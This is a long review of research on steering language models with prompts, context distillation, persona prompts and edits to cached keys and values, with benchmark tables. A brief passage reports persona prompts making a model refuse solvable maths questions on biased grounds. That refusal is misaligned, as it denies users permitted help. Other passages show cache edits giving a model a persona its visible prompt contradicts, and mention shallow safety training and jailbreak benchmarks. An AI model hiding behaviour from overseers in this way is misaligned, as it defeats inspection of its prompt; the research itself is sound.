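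The main test measured how often the models favoured the better reply in about 200 pairs, which covered helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other qualities. The prompt raised accuracy, and it helped larger models more, across sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Scores for harmlessness rose too, although the assistant in the prompt never refuses anything. The models apparently inferred a type of speaker from the conversations in the prompt, including traits that the conversations didn't show. This fits the theory that a prefix selects a behaviour learned in training.

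The prompt also made the models' sentence completions less toxic. But only the prompted models were explicitly asked for a non-toxic completion, so the conversations in the prompt may account for just part of the drop.

Crowd workers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the better replies. Askell and colleagues left out unprompted models, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a turn. The comparisons therefore don't measure the prompt's most basic effect, which is to make the model answer once and then stop. A shorter prompt with a single conversation won 47% of comparisons against the full prompt on the 52-billion-parameter model, and 44% on the 13-billion-parameter one. One conversation may have worked nearly as well as the full prompt, or the workers may have missed differences, since they preferred the larger of these two models only 55% of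 the time.

The prompt did little harm to the capabilities of large models. On Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, it slightly lowered accuracy at every size. It made small models worse at writing Python functions and the two largest models better. That improvement may be partly due to the wording of the prompted runs, which put the request inside a dialogue where the assistant says it has tested the function and knows it is correct. The prompt also filled most of the models' 8,192-token context window, leaving about 1,500 tokens for everything else.

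### Training the prompt into the weights

To free that space, Askell and colleagues trained the prompt's effect into the model. Simply fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would not do the same thing. For example, a model given a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 as its prefix predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list would instead teach the model to predict such lists, but not to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

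Their method, context distillation, trains the model without the prompt to predict what the original model predicts with it. If C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training, the loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 80% of the time and "What" 20% of the time with the prompt, but 10% and 90% of the time without it. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36. If training changes the unprompted figures to 60% and 40%, the divergence falls to 0.09.

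The team put the prompt before samples of ordinary training text and Stack Exchange questions and answers, and recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities without the prompt. The smaller models were therefore learning to imitate a larger model as well as learning the prompt's effect, which complicates comparisons at those sizes.

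Context distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many of the tests. It beat fine-tuning on the conversations, but most of that advantage disappeared when the team also gave the trained models a short prompt. Crowd workers chose the distilled version over the prompted one 46% of the time, which is weak evidence that the distilled version was slightly worse. A distilled model has no cached prompt entries that a server could delete or a long conversation could dilute.

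*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the new model on replies it generates without the prompt. It also reverses the divergence to KL(p_θ ‖ p₀), with the original model still given the prompt. The loss is then largest where the new model gives high probability to tokens that the prompted model gives low probability, so training corrects mistakes the new model actually makes.

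### Three examples and a preamble

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) showed that a much shorter prefix could compete with post-training. The 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, consists of a preamble describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three examples. In these, the user asks about renewable energy, for role-play as a detective, and how to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answers open by engaging with the request, often continue with a numbered list and end with a summary. In the answer about torture, the assistant comforts the user and suggests constructive steps.

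The team tested three base models on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary requests on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the replies to 200 harmful ones on safety. The table gives the average over these six qualities, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Maker's post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
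| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With plainly written examples and no preamble, Llama 2 7B reached only 3.18, so the style of the examples seems to matter a lot. Lin and colleagues modelled that style on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and judges from the same model family may favour it. But their human comparisons supported the same conclusions and agreed with the GPT-based judgments 87.8% of the time.

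### Where post-training changes a reply

In the same paper, Lin and colleagues examined what post-training had changed. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write replies, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the reply so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while factual words usually matched. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

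The KL divergence between the base and chat models was largest at the start of a reply and fell as the reply went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked on average among the base model's top five.

At every position, the base model was given the chat model's words up to that point, so these figures don't mean that it would have written 92% of the reply unaided. If the models' first choices agreed 77.7% of the time, independently at each position, they would agree on all of the first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since the models disagree most at the early positions.

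### Why the opening tokens matter

Each token of a reply becomes context for the rest, so an opening can determine what kind of text follows. After the words "Thank you for asking! The", base Llama 2 could answer the question fluently. A text that begins this way is very unlikely to continue as a list of exam questions.

The opening is also where a base model has the most options. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor,

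B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's distribution over replies of N tokens. Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely tokens. Post-training typically cut it by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of a reply by as much as from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that would be a drop from about 249,000 plausible openings to between two and three.

The branching factor usually fell as replies got longer, in both base and post-trained models. When Yang and colleagues replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. So the narrowing must come largely from the model conditioning on its own earlier tokens.

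They also tested whether a few words could steer a base model into responding like an assistant. The base model Llama 3 70B wrote most of each reply, but wherever its top choice had a low probability, the smaller, post-trained Llama 3 8B supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the reply, and they lowered the branching factor toward that of a post-trained model. The lower branching factor means that the replies became more predictable, but not necessarily better.

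*Nudging* (2024), which introduced the technique, gives an example of how much one token can matter. On arithmetic problems, the small model usually opened with "Sure". If it supplied only that token instead of a complete word, the base model would add "ly", and replies that began with "Surely" usually had worse answers.

Standard safety training also acts mostly on these opening tokens, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) and *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026).

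A prefix like URIAL probably matters most over the same few tokens, after which the indirect route through the reply takes over.

### Where the prompt falls short

The tests in the URIAL paper mostly used single requests and models from 2023. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared more models on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). Each MT-Bench task has a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives URIAL's score first and the post-trained version's second.

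| Model | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the post-trained versions only on first questions, and only with two models from the original study. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, its score on these questions rose by 0.10, while the post-trained version's rose by 1.59. Much of the gap therefore comes from better post-training.

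The follow-up scores are low partly because each URIAL example stops after one answer. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples raised it to 6.71, still a point below the post-trained version's score.

Some of URIAL's apparent success also came from how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, and their code penalised repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Random sampling hurts base models more than post-trained ones because base models spread probability over more tokens. In Yang and colleagues' tests on science and mathematics questions, the most random setting lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 63.5% for base Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for its post-trained version.

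Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to measure their effect. Removing either the preamble or the questions in the examples made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.95 with the complete examples and 6.83 with only the answers. With only the questions it scored 4.48, below the 6.25 it scored without examples. Answers taken from unrelated kinds of question lowered the score to 3.73. The model seems to use the prefix mainly as a sample of the text it should produce, which would explain why the preamble's rules added so little.

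The first-question score stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples, although Llama 3.1 8B could fit more than 200. Choosing examples by their effect on MT-Bench worked better. Adding three chosen this way raised the model's MT-Bench score to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the post-trained version. Selecting examples on the same benchmark inflates this result, but the same examples also raised the win rate on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, from 7.28% to 8.19%.

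On first questions, prompting Llama 3.1 8B with 3 to 30 examples worked better than fine-tuning it on the same examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more examples to match prompting's best score. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was consistently better, even though it used only single-turn examples. A prompt is thus a good substitute for a small amount of training, but less so in a conversation that goes beyond what its examples show.

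Later work hasn't overturned this result. In *RIDE* (2025), restyled examples let base Mistral 7B v0.1 beat its post-trained version on three datasets, but URIAL had already beaten that version on first-turn questions. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) extends the comparison to small and multilingual models and cites earlier evidence that examples help large models more reliably than small ones.

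### Base models that have already seen assistants

A prefix could look more powerful than it is when tested on a newer base model. The web now contains many conversations with chatbots, and a short hint may be enough for a model trained on them to imitate one. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) says that training on other models' output can't be ruled out for recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. The LessWrong post *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4, which describes an early version of the model that sometimes produced text resembling published transcripts of experiments on AI models.

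Anthropic's 2021 results suggest that a base model can act as an assistant without training on conversations with capable chatbots, which were rare online at the time. But the models' training data did include many similar exchanges, in which people politely answered questions on sites such as Stack Exchange.

Models trained only on old text could provide a better test. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They then fine-tuned it to follow instructions, in one version on just 1,000 examples with answers drawn from documents of the period. Their work doesn't show whether a prefix would have been enough. Even these old texts contain precedents for an assistant, such as catechisms, which teach through questions and answers.

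talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers a matched pair of 13-billion-parameter base models with the same design and training compute, one trained on text from before 1931 and the other on modern text. Putting the same prefix before both would show how much modern training data helps it work. A difference wouldn't isolate chatbot conversations, since modern text also includes online forums and help pages. The older model's data isn't perfectly clean either: Luo and colleagues point out that it can name the US president in 1936.

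## Tracing a persona prompt through the model

URIAL and Anthropic's 2021 prompt gave a base model samples of an assistant's replies. A persona prompt such as "As a head chef, review this plan" only names or describes a speaker, and post-trained models usually reply as that speaker. The model could condense the persona into the vector at the last token of the prompt and write the reply from that, or it could keep attending to the stored vectors of the persona's words as it writes. In the first case, a developer could save one vector and delete the text. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tested this on small post-trained models and found that one vector is far from enough.

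### Four prompts and a substitution test

Xu's prompts all have the form "As X, do Y", where X is a persona and Y is a task. For each pair, the model reads four versions:

- neither: "As a thoughtful person", with a request for advice on a difficult decision
- persona only: the chosen persona with that same request
- task only: "As a thoughtful person" with the chosen task
- both: the chosen persona with the chosen task

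Call the residual-stream vectors at one layer and position h₀, h_P, h_T and h_PT, in that order. The effect of the persona is Δ_P = h_P − h₀, and the effect of the task is Δ_T = h_T − h₀. If the two effects simply add up, then

h_PT ≈ h₀ + Δ_P + Δ_T.

To test whether this approximation closely preserves the model's predictions, Xu ran the prompt with both parts, replaced the vector at one layer and position with the predicted sum, and let the computation continue. The score is the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the replacement, over ten tokens of the original reply. Xu treats values below about 0.1 as practically no change.

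The table gives the median for Gemma 2 2B over 12 combinations of four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) and three tasks, such as writing a haiku about Monday mornings.

| Layer | Last prompt token | First reply token | Second reply token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |

Persona and task therefore add almost linearly where the prompt ends and the reply begins, at least in the early and middle layers. At layer 18, the divergence at the last prompt token reached 1.371. Results were similar in two small Qwen models and in a larger set of 48 combinations whose personas were at least a sentence long.

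The values at layer 6 are very low partly because little depends on that vector, since the layers above can still attend to the whole prompt and correct a poor replacement. The directions of the vectors are better evidence. At layer 14, with the longer personas, the actual combined effect at the last prompt token had a cosine similarity of 0.818 with the predicted sum. The persona and task effects had a similarity of only 0.171 with each other, so the match isn't merely a result of both effects pointing the same way.

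### Subtracting the persona and deleting it

Xu then checked whether the persona showed up in longer replies. Each of eight personas had a list of typical words, such as "reliability" for a software engineer and "seasonal" for a chef. Xu paired the personas with three review tasks, had the model write 80 tokens for each pair, and counted the replies that contained at least one word from the persona's list.

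| Condition | Replies with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Predicted sum substituted at the last prompt token, layer 14 | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Persona vector subtracted at the same place | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Persona text removed | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Subtracting the persona vector removed the persona words from one reply, while removing the persona text removed them from fifteen. The model evidently doesn't need whatever information the last prompt token holds about the persona while the text is in the prompt.

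Xu also takes the 58.3% as confirmation that the predicted sum preserves the persona. The word count can't confirm that, because replies scored slightly higher without the persona vector. It is also a loose measure of character, because several listed words, including "reliability" and "seasonal", come straight from the persona descriptions, so a model could score by repeating its prompt.

In the reverse test, Xu tried to supply the persona without its text. The prompt was "As a thoughtful person" followed by the task, and Xu replaced the vector at its last token with the predicted sum. Since that prompt already produces h₀ + Δ_T, the replacement amounts to adding Δ_P. The median KL divergence from the real persona's reply fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Even copying in the true vector from the prompt that contained the persona lowered it only to 2.64, closing about 13% of the gap. Making the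 replacement at three, five, seven and nine layers gave 2.81, 2.82, 3.04 and 3.01, respectively.

The layout of the cache explains why the replacement has so little effect on the reply. A replacement at layer 14 directly affects the prediction of only the reply's first token. It can affect later tokens only through that token or through the keys and values at the replaced position in the layers above. Every other entry in the cache still comes from a prompt about a thoughtful person.

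Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona text while it writes. This is plausible, but the reply could also get the persona indirectly, from the cached vectors of the task's tokens, which come after the persona text. Removing that text changes those vectors too, so the experiments don't rule this out. A direct test would delete the persona's cached vectors and keep the task's, or block the reply from attending to the persona, but Xu did neither. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and a larger model might condense more of a persona into one vector. The tests also covered only single, cooperative requests in English.

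### Changing the cache but not the text

Experiments with activation patching come closer to such a test. They copy internal vectors from one run of a model into another to find out which ones matter. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) reports that patching only the token that names the identity, in the first feed-forward layer, had nearly the same effect as patching every token there. The paper also identifies eight attention heads that strongly affect the answer, several of which gave extra attention to words for racial identities. Its hypothesis, which fits Xu's account, is that early layers build up information about the persona at the identity token and later attention heads retrieve it.

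In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) swapped cached keys and values between two personas in Llama 3.1 8B: Nurse Reyes, a deadpan emergency nurse, and Priya, an anxious and apologetic coding graduate. The system prompt described the nurse, and the user asked why a sourdough starter had died. The researchers then overwrote stored keys and values with those from a run as Priya. Replacing only layers 9 to 20 produced replies with 15.5 of Priya's typical expressions per 100 words, compared with 0.3 for layers 1 to 8. Replacing layers 21 to 31 produced 10.5, but the text became very repetitive.

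Priya's cache also contained entries for the reply generated under her persona, and those alone could have caused the effect. Sun and colleagues therefore ran both personas on identical reply tokens, so that any difference between the caches came from the persona. Replacing the middle layers still produced 10.7 expressions per 100 words, while replacing the early layers produced none. The cache can therefore carry a persona that the visible text contradicts. The study used one pair of personas and one question, with ten replies per condition. Many of Priya's expressions are hesitations such as "um" and "sorry", which a malfunctioning model might also produce.

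A model can also take part of its persona from the stored keys and values of its earlier replies. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. Without altering the text, they changed the stored keys and values of the model's own replies in layers 32 to 47 by about 15%, along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit and a language model ten times out of ten after it. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge's rating of how far the model had left the assistant role from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. The experiment is preliminary, and this persona grew out of the conversation rather than a system prompt.

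### Cache steering

If stored vectors carry behaviour, developers can try to change a model's behaviour by editing them. Belitsky and colleagues call their method for doing this cache steering. Their edit to Llama 3.2 3B raised its science score and lowered its arithmetic score.

1. Build pairs of prompts that end with the same question. Both contain solved examples, but only one of them includes the reasoning, which GPT-4o wrote.
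2. Run both prompts and record the last token's key and value at every layer. Subtract one prompt's vectors from the other's and average over all pairs. This gives a key difference S_k and a value difference S_v for each layer.
3. Let the model process a new prompt followed by a neutral token such as a line break, so that later tokens read the edited entry.
4. At every layer, change the stored key K to K + c_k S_k and the stored value V to V + c_v S_v, where c_k and c_v set the strength.
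5. Generate the reply without any further edits.

The edit lengthened replies from an average of 120 tokens to 287 across six models, while the written instruction "Let's think step by step" lengthened them only to 182. The edit had a smaller effect on accuracy. When the models always picked the most probable token, the edit raised accuracy in 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but the written instruction did better than the edit in 11 of them. With random sampling, the edit beat the unedited model in only 14 of the 24. The largest reported gain was on a set of mathematics problems, where Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.6%.

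Belitsky and colleagues also made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tested each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The replies followed the intended style 90% to 95% of the time for numbered steps, if-then chains and analogies, but only 35% of the time for a format that states a strategy and then carries it out, and 15% for a format with bracketed premises. In most of the failures, the edit produced the right opening but not the structure that should follow. Replies meant to state a strategy opened with "Strategy:", and many then repeated that word in a loop.

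### When a stored cache equals text

Precomputed cache entries can replace text exactly, as in prefix caching. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) stored the keys and values of reference paragraphs and loaded them before questions from HotpotQA. In all 700 comparisons, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama 3.1 8B, the models gave answers identical to those they gave with the paragraphs in the prompt. The model still attends to an entry for every stored token, and the entries still take up memory, although Pustovit counts the knowledge as delivered with zero tokens.

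Stored entries can replace the text exactly only if they match the ones the text would have produced. When Pustovit left out the special tokens that mark a system prompt, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.2% on Qwen and from 61.5% to 56.0% on Llama. Joining two separately stored texts, each starting at position 0, lowered accuracy on questions that link two passages from 84% to 78%. Processing the second text after the first brought accuracy back to 84.5%. Pustovit attributes the loss to the wrong positions, but processing the texts in order also let the second attend to the first, so positions may not account for the whole loss.

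A developer can therefore store a persona prompt in advance without losing anything, but only by keeping the cache entries for all its tokens. Pustovit also tried something closer to cache steering, using pairs of careful and careless code. Adding the difference between their stored values to a fresh cache made the models write more careful code. On a scale from 0 to 9, Qwen's score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama's from 1.47 to 2.47. With the examples in the prompt as text, the models scored 3.67 and 3.80, so the edit achieved about 43% of the text's gain for each model.

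Editing the middle third of the layers produced the whole gain on Qwen and most of it on Llama, while editing the last third did almost nothing. The middle layers are also roughly where Sun and colleagues could transfer a persona without making the text repetitive.

Pustovit changed only the values because editing the keys as well left just 27% of the outputs coherent. Llama and Qwen rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, so adding keys from different positions can scramble them. Belitsky and colleagues edited keys successfully, but only at a single position and with a small multiplier of about 0.3. Editing the values is also risky when the multiplier is large. Raising it from 2 to 3 reduced Qwen's coherent outputs from 100% to 20%. When the cache also held facts the model needed, a multiplier of 0.7 did no harm, but one of 2 cut accuracy from 72.5% to 40.5%.

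### A description only some heads can read

Memory Inception, a method from Liu and colleagues, lets only selected heads read a stored description, which places it between a full prompt and a single edit. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, those heads are in 5 of the 48 layers. The software chooses the heads by measuring how much better their queries match the description's keys than the keys of an opposite description.

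Memory Inception also changes how attention is divided between the description and the conversation. An ordinary head divides it in proportion to the summed exponentials of each part's scores, while Memory Inception uses the averages. In the earlier example, 50 prefix tokens with a score of 2 received 7% of a head's attention against 5,000 tokens with a score of 0. With averages, the prefix receives e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 88%, however long the conversation gets. Liu and colleagues also store the keys without a position, so the description never moves further from the current token.

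The number of layers the description needs depends on the trait. One layer was enough to make Qwen3 more agreeable, which is close to its default behavior, but making it neurotic took at least ten. The score for free writing is the shift in the intended trait minus the drift in the others. Qwen3 scored 0.440 with the hidden description and 0.260 with a visible prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.602 with the hidden description and −0.524 with the visible prompt, because its other traits drifted more than the intended one moved.

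Liu and colleagues used the method to store advice on solving physics problems, rather than a trait. Qwen3 scored 76.9% with the stored advice, 75.4% with the same advice as text and 73.9% with no advice. On a set of applied mathematics problems, the text worked better, scoring 67.3% against 63.8% for the stored advice.

### Steered states that stay in the cache

Most work on steering edits the residual stream rather than the cache. Activation steering adds a vector at one or more layers for every token the model writes. The layers above compute keys and values from the altered vectors and cache the results. After a steered reply of 300 tokens, each of those layers holds 300 altered cache entries when the next turn begins, and the software then adds the vector again. Sun and colleagues mention this effect, called cache contamination, as a known problem in multi-turn conversations.

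*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compared ways of steering Qwen3-8B over 20 turns. With a standard steering method, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the intended concept fell from 36% at the first turn to 10% at the last, because the model got stuck in repetition. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%, but the replies stayed fluent. With the paper's own steering method, it fell from 93% to 80%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a milder effect in Llama 3.3 70B. In one of two tests, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn with one method and stayed level with another.

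These figures don't show how much of the damage comes from the cache. Once a reply contains a loop, its visible text makes further repetition more likely, even if the stored vectors were computed without steering. Recomputing the cache from the same text without steering would separate the two causes. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggests that the stored vectors matter, since changing them alone changed the model's character. The effects of cache steering shouldn't build up like this because it alters one position once, but Belitsky and colleagues tested it only on single questions.

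### Why one edit can set a habit but not replace a persona

One edited token can do the work of an additional prompt token, but only for some queries. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove this for a single attention head when everything else stays fixed. Suppose an existing token has the value v₁ and the exponential of its score is a₁, and the prompt token would have v₂ and a₂. The head's output is the same if the existing token instead has

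a = a₁ + a₂ and v = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂).

If a₁ is 2, a₂ is 1, v₁ is 0 and v₂ is 3, the edited token needs a value of 1. A later token has a different query and might match the prompt token better, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 4. The right value would then be 12 / 5 = 2.4, but the edited token still has a value of 1.

Longer prompts make this worse. In a head with 128-dimensional keys, replacing one prompt token leaves at least 126 independent directions in which the query can change without breaking the match. Replacing a 50-token persona may leave only 77, and replacing a 127-token persona may leave none.

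Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, reaches the same conclusion from the models' behaviour. Jumle turned statements such as "My dog's name is Pepper" into vectors and added them to Qwen3.5 models in later conversations on the same topic. The models used a stored fact properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the statement was in the context. At higher strength, one model answered a question about the dog's name with "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Jumle argues that such a vector is a fixed average of an effect that attention would otherwise recompute for each question, so it keeps only what is the same for every question.

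General leanings, such as being vegetarian, did somewhat better. On a scale from −1 to 1, the vectors moved recommendations in the right direction by 0.20 and 0.11 in the two models, while the text moved them by 0.72 and 0.81. The vectors could also turn a dislike into a like. When Jumle computed the vector for "I can't stand jazz music" by comparing the statement with no statement at all, the model tended to recommend jazz. The vector kept the topic but lost the negation. Comparing the statement with its opposite, "I'm a huge jazz fan", preserved the dislike.

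A fixed vector suits a habit such as reasoning in steps because the change needed is much the same for every question. The habit also tends to continue once it starts, since a reply that opens with "Step 1" is likely to go on to a second step. Zhu and Zhu found that steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and could still influence the format of an answer after a long stretch of reasoning.

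The effect of a detailed persona depends much more on the question. One of Xu's personas is a doctor who listens carefully to symptoms, considers several diagnoses and avoids alarming the patient. These traits matter at different points in a reply, and because the persona text is in the cache, each new token can attend to the words relevant to it.

Xu's failed replacement doesn't set a firm limit on what an edit can do. Xu used the persona vector at its natural strength, whereas Belitsky and colleagues edited every layer and got their best results on one model by multiplying the value difference by six. Xu also required a close match to one reply, while Belitsky and colleagues counted a longer or more methodical answer as a change of habit. A stronger edit might carry more of a persona, but with a greater risk of loops. Methods that keep several entries, such as Memory Inception and prefix-tuning,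 have more capacity because different queries can draw on different entries.

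## Persona prompts and the accuracy of answers

A model can attend to a persona's words throughout its reply without answering any better. People who write "You are a physicist" usually want more accurate answers about physics, but the prompt may change only the style of the answer or the model's willingness to give one. Either change can look like a change in ability, because most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, and a judge may rate a detailed, confident reply above a plain one that is equally correct.

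### Early results that disagreed

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT a role that suited the task, such as an excellent mathematics teacher. Its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words. The puzzle is easier for a model that writes down each letter in turn than for one that answers at once, so a role could produce a gain this large merely by making the model show its work. Kong and colleagues describe role-play as a trigger for step-by-step reasoning.

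In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) found no such gain on factual questions. They tested 162 roles, including 112 occupations, on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects, using nine open models from four families. Each role appeared in four templates, such as "You are a lawyer" and "You are talking to a lawyer". No role did significantly better than the question alone, and a few lowered accuracy. Accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points higher with roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, than with other roles. These results are compatible with Kong's, because written reasoning helps less with recalling a fact than with solving a puzzle.

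Personas can also do harm. *Bias Runs Deep* (Shashank Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on 24 reasoning datasets, using 19 personas that specified a race, gender, religion, disability or political affiliation. In ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of the personas produced measurable bias, according to *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Costa Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026). Sometimes the bias showed only in the reasoning. In other cases it was explicit, as when the model refused to answer a question on the grounds that such a person lacked the mathematical knowledge. These refusals lower the score without showing whether the model could have solved the problem.

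### Picking the best of 162 roles

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how accurate the models would be if someone picked the best role for each question with hindsight. Accuracy rose substantially, but luck alone would produce some of that rise. On a question with four options, ten independent guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, and this experiment had 162 roles. The answers under different roles are far from independent, but picking roles with hindsight still counts a question as correct when a change of role produced the right answer by luck.

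In practice, the role has to be chosen before the answer is known. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods of choosing it, including a small language model they trained to predict the best role for each question. Most methods did only slightly better than choosing at random, and with Qwen2.5 72B they did worse.

Testing many personas also produces false positives. If none of 162 roles had any effect, about eight would still look significant at the usual 5% level. A report that one persona helps is therefore weak evidence unless the researchers corrected for the number they tested.

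### Expert personas on tests of knowledge

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried to explain the mixed results by separating types of task. They gave six modest-sized models twelve personas. Eight were experts matched to the categories of MT-Bench, such as mathematics and writing, and four described a way of behaving, such as that of a safety monitor. The table gives results for five of the models, the last two of which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

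| Model | MMLU, no added persona | MMLU, average of all personas | MMLU, matched persona | MT-Bench, none / matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 7.56 / 7.53 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 8.74 / 7.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% | 7.23 / 7.46 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 6.51 / 6.73 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% | 6.78 / 6.73 |

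Every model lost accuracy on MMLU, by between 1.4 and 22.1 points. Llama's result on the social science questions is especially odd, because its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. For those questions, Hu and colleagues used a description of a helpful assistant as the persona because they had no matching expert.

The scoring method may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The software took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the next token, rather than having the models write out an answer. If a persona makes a model more likely to start with a sentence, all four letters become unlikely, and their order may no longer reflect the model's knowledge. Letting the models write their answers would show how much knowledge they had really lost.

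Hu and colleagues conclude from the MT-Bench ratings that personas help with writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information and science, but hurt mathematics, coding and the humanities. Their detailed results make this conclusion less certain, because the effects differ between models. The extraction persona raised Llama's score by 1.65 and lowered Mistral's by 2.73. The writing persona raised Qwen's score by 0.10 and lowered the scores of the other two ordinary models. Each category has only ten questions, so many of the smaller changes could be noise.

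In one example, a persona made Mistral's answer worse. The task was to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, the model noted that only one of the 36 outcomes gives a total below 3 and correctly answered 35/36. As a "rigorous mathematician", it wrongly counted nine such outcomes.

The persona's length also mattered. In one comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. Where personas helped, longer ones tended to help more. Placement mattered mainly for Llama, which gained more and lost less with the persona in the system prompt than in the user's message. Placement made little difference for Qwen or for Mixtral, the sixth model.

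To keep the gains without the losses, Hu and colleagues built PRISM, a variant of context distillation. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona and compares the two answers in both orders. A small LoRA add-on then learns the behaviour behind the winning persona answers, and a gate switches it on or off for each new question. With Qwen2.5 7B, the gate used the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of safety prompts. The MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, while the MT-Bench average rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

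*Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from the Wharton School, tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, even when they matched the subject. Personas with little knowledge, such as a young child, often lowered accuracy.

### Changing what a model will answer

Personas had a clearer effect on refusals. Hu and colleagues tested 79 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A long description of a safety monitor raised the number of refusals from 42 (53.2%) to 56 (70.9%), while the short label "You are a safety monitor" added only seven. The personas made the model refuse more often without changing its underlying knowledge.

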